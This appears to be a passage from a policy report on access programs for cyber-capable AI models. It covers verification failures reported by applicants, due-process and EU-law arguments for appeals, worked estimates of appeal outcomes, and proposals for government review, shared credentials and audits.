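*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a security researcher who already belonged to Anthropic's cyber program. Persona's identity check appeared to succeed, but OpenAI's website then told the researcher to retry. OpenAI's support replied that its program allowed no retries or appeals. A colleague on the same team had gained access after trying several devices.

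*Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes another applicant, who recorded the data passing between their browser and OpenAI. The data listed the account as eligible both before and after the identity check, but marked the check as failed. The applicant accepted that the failure might be genuine and asked only whether OpenAI had stored Persona's result correctly. Support repeatedly answered that it could not override results or offer an appeal. Someone with access to both Persona's and OpenAI's records could have answered the question by comparing them.

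Repeated attempts can make the problem worse. Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, reported about ten failed attempts with a Saudi identity card and passport. In the same thread, a user in South Korea reported more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national identity card. The system then began rejecting the account before checking any document, so the user could not try a newly issued passport. Limiting attempts is a reasonable defence against people testing forgeries, but the company should warn applicants before they reach the limit.

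*Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes a similar problem. The applicant, a lifelong resident of Estonia with Russian citizenship, had bought a €94 hardware key to meet OpenAI's security rules, but kept getting a message that photos of their residence permit couldn't be verified. They could not tell whether to take a better photo or use a different document.

OpenAI's staff separated three problems in a reply to *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*. They told users affected by a fault at OpenAI to follow the instructions in their email, and users whose check had stalled to contact Support. Users whose verification OpenAI had denied could not retry or appeal. The division is sensible, but applicants can't use it until they know which group they are in.

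These threads attract people with problems, so they don't show how often verification fails, and some of the applicants may not have qualified. But even a correct refusal confuses an applicant who thinks it is a software bug.

### How much procedure is enough?

American courts use a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone before it takes something away. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote to tell him that his disability appeared to have ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more information. He disputed part of its description of his condition, but the agency confirmed its decision. He sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped.

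The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of extra safeguards

The Court had required hearings before welfare payments stopped, but it thought a mistake would probably hurt Eldridge less than someone on welfare, because disability benefits were not based on financial need. His case also depended mainly on medical reports, which he could answer in writing. The agency had given him its reasons and let him see its evidence. He could still have a full hearing after his benefits stopped, and would receive back payments if he won.

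For access programs, the first factor varies between applicants. Several users in the Estonian applicant's thread had switched to Claude after Anthropic approved them, so OpenAI's refusal probably harmed them less. It would do more harm to a hospital analyst who is allowed to use only one company's model. None of them can get anything like back payments, because access granted in March can't stop an attack in February. Access reviews therefore need to be faster than reviews of benefits.

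On the second factor, OpenAI has admitted one fault in its verification process, and some identity-checking systems have high error rates. A written reply is most useful when the applicant knows something the reviewer doesn't, for instance that a tester's certificate is under a maiden name. An interview might help a reviewer judge intent, but it could also favour applicants who lie confidently.

The third factor includes the public's interest in keeping a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it, and the time reviewers spend. For a basic tier, the risk of misuse and the staff time are both small enough to justify a written review of almost any refusal. For advanced biology, the risk of admitting someone who would misuse the model matters much more than the staff time.

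### What the law requires

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to pass the *Mathews* test. An applicant might have a better argument if officials effectively made the decision, which could happen with Specialized Access because Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. The applicant would still have to show that the government was responsible for the refusal, and that access to a model counts as liberty or property.

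European law gives some individuals a stronger claim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person ask for human involvement, give their view and contest the decision.

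This right would not help the four testers' firm, because it belongs to people, not companies. It also doesn't apply if an employee genuinely considers the application before the company refuses it. An independent researcher who needs the model to earn a living would have a better case than a hobbyist, because a refusal would affect the researcher more. OpenAI's help pages don't explain whether software alone refuses individuals. If it does, and a refusal affects someone seriously enough, giving them no way to contest it would be hard to defend in Europe.

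The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its position on the package in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still has to negotiate the final law (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing article applies until the EU adopts a new text.

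The Digital Services Act, which also gives researchers access to platform data, requires online platforms to run a free electronic complaints system under Article 20, according to *Obligations for providers of online platforms* by the Bulgarian regulator CRC. Users have at least six months to complain about certain decisions, including the suspension of all or part of a service, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

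Those rules would suit access programs well but probably don't cover them, because they concern content moderation by platforms that share users' content with the public. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the Act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that ChatGPT's new legal status as a very large search engine brings duties such as risk assessments and audits from January 2027, but that the status of its chat function remains unsettled. None of this gives applicants whom Daybreak has refused a clear right to complain.

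### What would happen if everyone appealed?

In the earlier invented example, reviewers refused 517 people, of whom 499 were honest and 18 were misusers. Suppose all of them appeal, and appeals succeed for 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the misusers. Then 399 honest people gain access, and the expected number of wrongful approvals rises from 2 to 3.8.

That is a good trade for a basic tier. If a misuser does 100 times as much harm as an honest user does good, the appeals produce 399 units of benefit and 180 of harm. But if the ratio is 1,000, the harm rises to 1,800 units, far more than the benefit. An appeal that admits 10% of misusers is no safer than letting everyone reapply.

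The next table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. Appeals do more good than harm when the ratio of a misuser's harm to an honest user's benefit is below the value in the last column.

| Assumption | Honest people admitted | Misusers admitted, on average | Highest acceptable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone appeals, and 10% of misusers succeed | 399 | 1.8 | about 220 |
| Detailed reasons help 20% of misusers succeed | 399 | 3.6 | about 110 |
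| Only a fifth of honest people appeal, but every misuser does | 80 | 1.8 | about 44 |
| Better evidence cuts misusers' success to 2% | 399 | 0.4 | about 1,100 |

The third row shows why an appeal should be easy to file. A long form might discourage busy hospital staff more than a determined criminal, so the people who still appealed would be more dangerous as a group. The fourth row shows the result that higher tiers need. Reviewers could get closer to it by phoning a client or checking a certificate with its issuer, instead of rereading the same documents.

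One reviewer would need about six and a half weeks to handle 517 appeals at half an hour each. A company could manage that, but it should assign extra staff so that appeals don't delay new applicants.

### How often do real appeals succeed?

Anthropic publishes the results of appeals against account bans. These results are the closest available comparison, although banning an account is different from refusing someone special access.

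| Source and period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

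The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in 2026, while the number of bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. The published totals don't show which. The percentages are also approximate, because Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later period than when the user filed it.

These rates can't show how many bans were wrong, because people appealed only about 3.5% of bans in the first half of 2026. Many of the people who didn't appeal may have been spammers who knew they had broken the rules, but some honest users may have given up or never noticed the ban.

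Access appeals should probably succeed more often than appeals against bans. Anthropic bans people for reasons such as repeated policy violations, whereas most refused applicants in the invented example had done nothing wrong. If only 10.6% of the refused applicants' appeals succeeded, about 55 people would gain access, leaving at least 444 honest applicants without it.

### Reasons that don't help forgers

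Detailed reasons for a refusal could show a forger what to fix, as with export denials. But Anthropic already publishes what it wants from Red Team applicants, so telling a refused applicant which item they failed reveals little more.

Coded reasons would let a company explain the outcome without revealing how it detects forgeries. A short list could cover most cases:

| Reason | What the applicant could do |
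|---|---|
| The check did not finish | Retry without penalty |
| The document was unreadable, or the program does not accept it | Take a new photo or choose from a list of accepted documents |
| A name, address or registration number did not match | Correct the stated item |
| The applicant missed a published requirement | Send the missing evidence, or reapply after meeting the requirement |
| The work falls outside the tier | Clarify the work or choose another tier |
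| The reviewer could not confirm the intended use | Ask for a second review |

Much of the material for a list of refusal reasons already exists. OpenAI's *API organization verification*, which covers a different verification process, lists common causes of failure, including blurry documents, selfies that don't match, ineligible organisations and technical faults, but OpenAI won't tell applicants which cause applied to them. The five considerations that Anthropic published in early October, such as whether it could confirm what an organisation does, could also become reasons in a refusal notice.

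Reviewers should use the last reason in the table for ordinary doubts, such as a vague description of the work, as well as for suspected fraud. If they used it only for suspected fraud, it would warn a misuser that the reviewers had noticed something. Some honest applicants would then get an unhelpful answer, so the company should track how often reviewers choose this reason, because the codes aren't explaining much if half of all refusals cite it.

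A company could measure how much giving reasons for refusals helps dishonest applicants. It could hire testers to apply with false documents, give coded reasons to half of those it refuses and no reason to the rest, then compare how many in each group get in on a second attempt. If the codes make little difference, the company has no good reason to withhold them from honest applicants.

### A second reviewer and secret evidence

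The second reviewer should look at the evidence before reading the first reviewer's conclusion, because a confident note such as "report looks fake" could influence their judgment. They should also accept new evidence, since many mistakes will come from missing facts.

Some refusals will depend on information that the company can't share. Suppose another AI company warns Anthropic that an applicant's payment card was also charged for an account used to write ransomware. Revealing the warning could spoil an investigation. But the card might have been stolen, or a former employee might have used it, and the applicant can't offer either explanation without knowing about the warning.

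The company could tell the applicant only that the concern involves a payment method, and ask who has used it. If even that would reveal too much, the company could give an employee full access to the file and have them argue the applicant's side. The employee could look for innocent explanations, such as a report that the card was stolen. This would protect applicants less than letting them answer for themselves, because the employee may not know enough about the applicant's business to find the right explanation.

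Applicants may also have information they need to keep confidential. One user in the *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem* thread objected when Support asked for screen recordings that contained highly sensitive information. The four testers could face a similar problem if an unredacted contract would win their appeal but their client had forbidden them to send copies. If the client agreed, a reviewer could read the contract on a video call and record only that it confirmed permission for the test.

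### When a company withdraws access

A company should normally warn users and let them respond before ending their access. The right process depends on its reason for doing so.

Billing problems are the easiest to handle. The user who started the *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* thread lost access on July 7 because their paid plan had lapsed. They subscribed again and submitted the same identity documents, but could not regain access. In *Trusted Access Lost After Upgrading to Pro (Verification Error)*, another user reported losing access right after moving to a more expensive plan. A missed payment has no bearing on whether someone will misuse a model, so the company could pause access and restore it automatically when the user pays.

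OpenAI requires individuals who lost access because of their security setup to verify their identity again. This is reasonable because an intruder may have removed the account's hardware key. But it would be excessive to also make a user who lost their key prove again that they need the model if their work had not changed.

If a company suspects misuse, it may have to suspend access before asking the user about it. It should then explain the suspension as soon as it safely can and have someone review it within days. Often it can restrict access instead of ending it. For example, if an automated warning suggests the four testers attacked the wrong network, the company could block further live attacks while it checks the client's permission, but still let them use the model to write their report. If the evidence suggests somebody is using their account to build ransomware, the company should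 suspend all special access until a reviewer knows who is responsible.

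## Who should make and check access decisions?

AI companies should keep deciding routine applications, under published criteria and with outside auditors checking their work. Government review makes sense for the few access tiers where one person's misuse could do enormous harm, provided officials publish their criteria and answer for their part in each decision. In 2026 the US government helped choose the users of several models without publishing its criteria or answering for its part in the decisions.

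There are four main ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who holds the evidence | Who answers for errors | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company decides alone | The company | The company | The company | The company, if it offers appeals |
| The company decides with government review | Both | The company has the application and usage records; the government has its own intelligence | Unclear, unless they agree in advance | Unclear, unless they agree in advance |
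| A public authority licenses users | Lawmakers and the authority | The authority, with usage records from the company | The authority, to lawmakers and the courts | A separate official or tribunal, then perhaps a court |
| An independent body accredits users for several companies | The body, after consulting companies and defenders | The body has the application; each company has its usage records | The body for its checks, and each company for the access it gives | A panel at the body that did not make the original decision |

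Anthropic decides Defense Access applications itself and reviews Specialized Access with the government. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI yet relies on a public licence or a shared accreditation for its cyber program.

### The case against private gatekeepers

Critics of the current programs object that a few companies decide, without agreed criteria, who may use the best tools for defending important systems. Most people would accept that credible defenders should get a dangerous model first, but they would disagree about who those defenders are. An American company may think of the businesses that run American banks and power grids, while someone in a smaller country may think of the national cyber agency.

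The choice is harder when a government asks for access. The company has to judge whether officials will use it to protect hospitals or to spy on their opponents, and decide what to do about an ally that is becoming less democratic. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy, and a company's staff have no special authority to settle the question.

The companies also face little accountability. A refused applicant can't vote the reviewers out and has few ways to challenge them in court. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also declined to name the 150 organisations it added to Project Glasswing in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Thieves could use a public list to work out whose accounts are worth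 stealing, but without one, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic chose well.

AI companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had often given early access to major business customers. There could be a good reason for this, since large customers often run systems that many people rely on. The conflict of interest is greater when the applicant is a competitor. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Security, and a start-up that wants to build a rival code scanner on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic refused, the start-up couldn't tell whether the company was protecting the public or its own sales.

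### The companies' case

The developer usually knows the model best. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a single AI chip to search for ways around the model's safeguards, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company can also look for patterns across an account's conversations, which helps distinguish persistent attackers from security professionals who ask similar questions. An outside reviewer would see those patterns only if the company shared them.

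Companies can also decide faster. Anthropic has a two-day target for Defense Access decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each organisation in depth with the government.

The third argument is that companies deal with the consequences of misuse. If an approved user attacks somebody, the company has to close the account, explain itself to customers and perhaps defend a lawsuit, so it has a good reason to avoid wrongful approvals. The same pressure can make it too strict, because a wrongful refusal may cost it only a subscription.

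Together, these arguments support having companies review applications and monitor users. They are much weaker reasons for letting companies write the criteria in private or be the only judge of complaints about their decisions.

### How the US government began choosing users

Anthropic involved the government in some of its access decisions. Besides the joint reviews for Specialized Access, it enrolled the first members of its life-sciences program in partnership with the government. In September, it was coordinating with officials on offering Mythos 5.1 to more American and foreign organisations. The rules for Specialized Access don't identify the agency involved or specify what happens if the agency and Anthropic disagree, so a refused applicant can't tell who objected.

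Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and science policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source said officials had intervened because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies the next day. It had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI said that it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The preview lasted 13 days before OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT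 Work tool*, 2026).

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it had reason to fear the consequences of refusing, because the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks earlier. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", partly because it kept the model from defenders. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

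The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, according to a letter described in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). A source told Reuters that the partners included more than 100 companies and institutions. The administration did not explain how it would vet them.

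An executive order that President Trump signed in early June had already called for a voluntary framework to review powerful models before release. Developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together, according to a law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

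The administration finished the framework in August but did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the list of trusted partners was also private. Companies were competing to join without knowing the requirements, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America".

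It is also unclear whether officials accept responsibility for these choices, and an applicant can't appeal to an official who denies having made a decision. CNBC's sources said in July that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official replied that it did not approve private companies' releases.

### When parts of the NSA lost Mythos

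The June order that barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 also disrupted the government's work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency learned on June 19 that they would lose access. The agency's red teams, which had used Mythos to test the security of internal networks, reportedly lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing. Another source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older agreements.

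The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was already in a dispute with Anthropic. But Defense One attributed the NSA's loss of access to the export restrictions, which had led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone.

The case shows that a government can cut off useful defenders by mistake, just as a company can. The Under Secretary in charge of export controls later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order, so officials who relied on the model may have had no chance to object. Anyone with the power to withdraw a model should first check which defenders are using it and, if the danger allows, give them a few days to finish or move their work. Important agencies should also have access to a second company's model.

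### Political favour, secrecy and nationality

Officials who choose users in private could reward their friends. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, gives two hypothetical examples. An administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. A president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

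People with different political views have objected to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger AI regulation, argued that safety rules don't work if only technology companies know them.

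Government involvement doesn't remove commercial interests, either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), while companies that officials hadn't invited to the August meetings did not know what it contained. The largest developers could therefore influence rules that their smaller competitors couldn't read. It is reasonable to keep the government's hacking tests classified, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but the requirements for becoming a trusted partner don't need the same protection.

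A national government also tends to put its own citizens first. The June order, which TechSpot says gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice, could have stopped the company's employees in Canada and Britain from using the models, DW reported. According to Axios, it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. A hospital in Kenya has even less influence over officials in Washington than over an American company that wants its business.

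### When is government review worth the delay?

The best argument for government review is that officials may have evidence a company can't get. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) repeated a report that the June restrictions were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. The report was unconfirmed, and a suspicion about one group is a weak reason to bar every foreigner. But an intelligence agency could recognise a front company even if it had genuine registration papers and a convincing website.

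The value of such evidence depends on how much delay it causes. In the earlier invented example, a company approved 9,481 honest applicants and two misusers. Suppose a government check would stop one of those misusers but make everyone wait another four weeks. If the benefit of access is spread evenly over a year, each honest user loses about 7.7% of it, which adds up to the full benefit of about 730 users. The check is worthwhile only if a misuser does more than about 730 times as much harm as an honest user does good.

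A two-day check would lower the figure to about 52. A four-week check would put it at about 365 if applicants could meanwhile use a lower tier that gave them half the benefit. Government review therefore suits Specialized Access and advanced biology better than routine malware analysis. Officials could also reduce delays by checking names against their records within days and reserving longer reviews for applicants who raise a specific concern.

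For any joint decision, the company and the government agency should agree on who has the final say. The company could decide whether the work fits the tier, while the agency decides whether its own evidence justifies a refusal. Each would explain its decision as far as security allowed and hear complaints about it.

### Would a public licence be better?

A licensing authority could act under a published law, search government records and prosecute applicants who lie. The US program that clears scientists to handle dangerous pathogens already works similarly and lets refused scientists appeal in writing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has argued that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. A civilian agency would be easier to question than an unnamed group of officials, though political appointees could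 still influence it.

The main weakness of licensing would be that it is slow, judging by export licences and security clearances. Licences would also need frequent updates as models changed, and an American authority might have little interest in processing applications from abroad. Licensing makes most sense for a small number of users whose work is very dangerous and can wait. A volunteer who needs help with a new computer worm should not have to apply for a licence.

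A public body could also bring in defenders whom companies overlook. A draft bill from June would have two US government bodies, CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), help open-source maintainers. Maintainers could receive funding to find and fix flaws through controlled access to selected frontier models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). This would give more defenders access without requiring everyone else to get a licence.

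### One credential for several companies

An independent body could check applicants once and issue a credential that several AI companies accept, much as one federal agency can accept a clearance that another has granted. It might work like this:

1. An applicant gives the body proof of identity, evidence of past work and details of its account security.
2. The body issues a digital credential that lists what it checked and expires after, say, a year.
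3. The applicant presents the credential to an AI company, which confirms that it is genuine and that the body has not cancelled it.
4. The company decides which tier suits the planned work and monitors how the applicant uses the model.
5. If the company confirms serious misuse, it informs the body, which can suspend the credential and hear the holder's side.

The four penetration testers could then send their certificates, client references and proof that their firm exists just once. Volunteers might benefit even more if the body accepted a foundation's word about their work.

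Anthropic already accepts a testing firm's accreditation from CREST or from CHECK, a British scheme for firms that test government systems. These accreditations are evidence of competence, but their issuers did not design them to decide who should have access to a dangerous model. As an alternative to creating a new organisation, an existing issuer could add checks on account security and insider threats.

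The main danger is that one wrongful refusal would deny an applicant access at every company. Suppose all 10,000 applicants in the invented example want access from two companies, and every reviewer refuses 5% of honest applicants and 90% of misusers. The table assumes that two companies reviewing separately would make mistakes independently.

| Result | Two separate reviews | One shared review |
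|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants refused by both companies | About 25 | 499 |
| Misusers approved by at least one company, on average | 3.8 | 2 |
| Misusers approved by both companies, on average | 0.2 | 2 |
| Reviews needed | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Compared with two separate reviews, the shared review halves the work and lets fewer misusers in, but leaves about 20 times as many honest people with no access. The real difference in honest people shut out would be smaller, because someone with no public record might fail both separate reviews for the same reason. Companies should therefore keep a direct route to a basic tier for people without the credential. A direct route would be harder to justify for advanced biology, because it would also give refused misusers another chance.

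A stolen credential would give a thief access at every company that accepts it. Tying the credential to a physical security key would make a copied file useless without the key, and companies could check whether the credential has been cancelled each time a user signs in. When one company issues a warning, the others should review the account but not automatically suspend it, because a false alarm could then stop a defender's work everywhere.

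Under American competition law, courts can treat an agreement among competitors not to serve a customer as an illegal boycott. A shared credential would carry less legal risk if the accrediting body published its criteria, let anyone apply, and left each company free to accept or refuse the holder. Companies could send the body evidence of misuse without exchanging prices, sales plans or general lists of customers. They should still get legal advice, because even a sensible safety standard could keep out a competitor.

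The body's funding could also bias its decisions. If only successful applicants paid it, it would earn more by approving more people, and if AI companies paid for everything, it might favour their largest customers. Charging a fixed fee for each application, whatever the result, would reduce the incentive to approve. Defenders and smaller AI companies should also have seats on the board.

Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common way to score the severity of techniques for bypassing safeguards, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. A common scale wouldn't help anyone judge an applicant, but it might have helped in June, when Anthropic and a former White House adviser described the same bypass in very different terms.

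### Public reports and outside audits

Every three months, companies could publish the number of applications, approvals, refusals and unfinished cases for each tier. They should also give the typical wait and the wait for the slowest tenth, including applications that are still open in both figures. They should report how many refusals followed a government objection, to give the public some idea of how often officials influence decisions. For Specialized Access, yearly totals would be safer, because a quarterly report of a single refusal might identify the applicant.

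These figures would be comparable only if companies used the same definitions. One company might measure waiting time from when an applicant opens the form, and another from when it has received every document. Companies might also meet a waiting-time target by refusing difficult cases quickly, so outsiders need to look at individual decisions as well as the totals.

An auditor could test for commercial favouritism by comparing large customers with other applicants who sent similar evidence. Suppose the auditor examined 200 applications from each group and found that the company had approved 95% of the large customers and 85% of the others. A gap that big would rarely arise by chance. The company should have to explain it, though it wouldn't prove favouritism, because the large customers might have had better security. The auditor could also check whether sales staff had contacted the reviewers.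 A tier with only a few dozen applicants is too small for this comparison, so the auditor should read every file.

Congress is considering outside audits of AI developers more generally. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under the lawmakers' plan, according to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI would license private auditors, and each large developer would have to hire one. The auditors would tell CAISI whether the developer was following its own safety framework and whether that framework was adequate.

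Such an audit would cover access decisions only if the developer's framework included them. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to put their access criteria in the framework and give auditors a sample of approvals and refusals. Developers would choose and pay their auditors, which could make the auditors lenient, so CAISI should recheck some of the sampled decisions.

Private auditors may not be able to see classified evidence. An agency's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, could examine the government's part in access decisions and publish the number of objections the inspector general finds unjustified. Congress could also require the agency to record its reasons when it objects, so that officials couldn't invent them afterwards.
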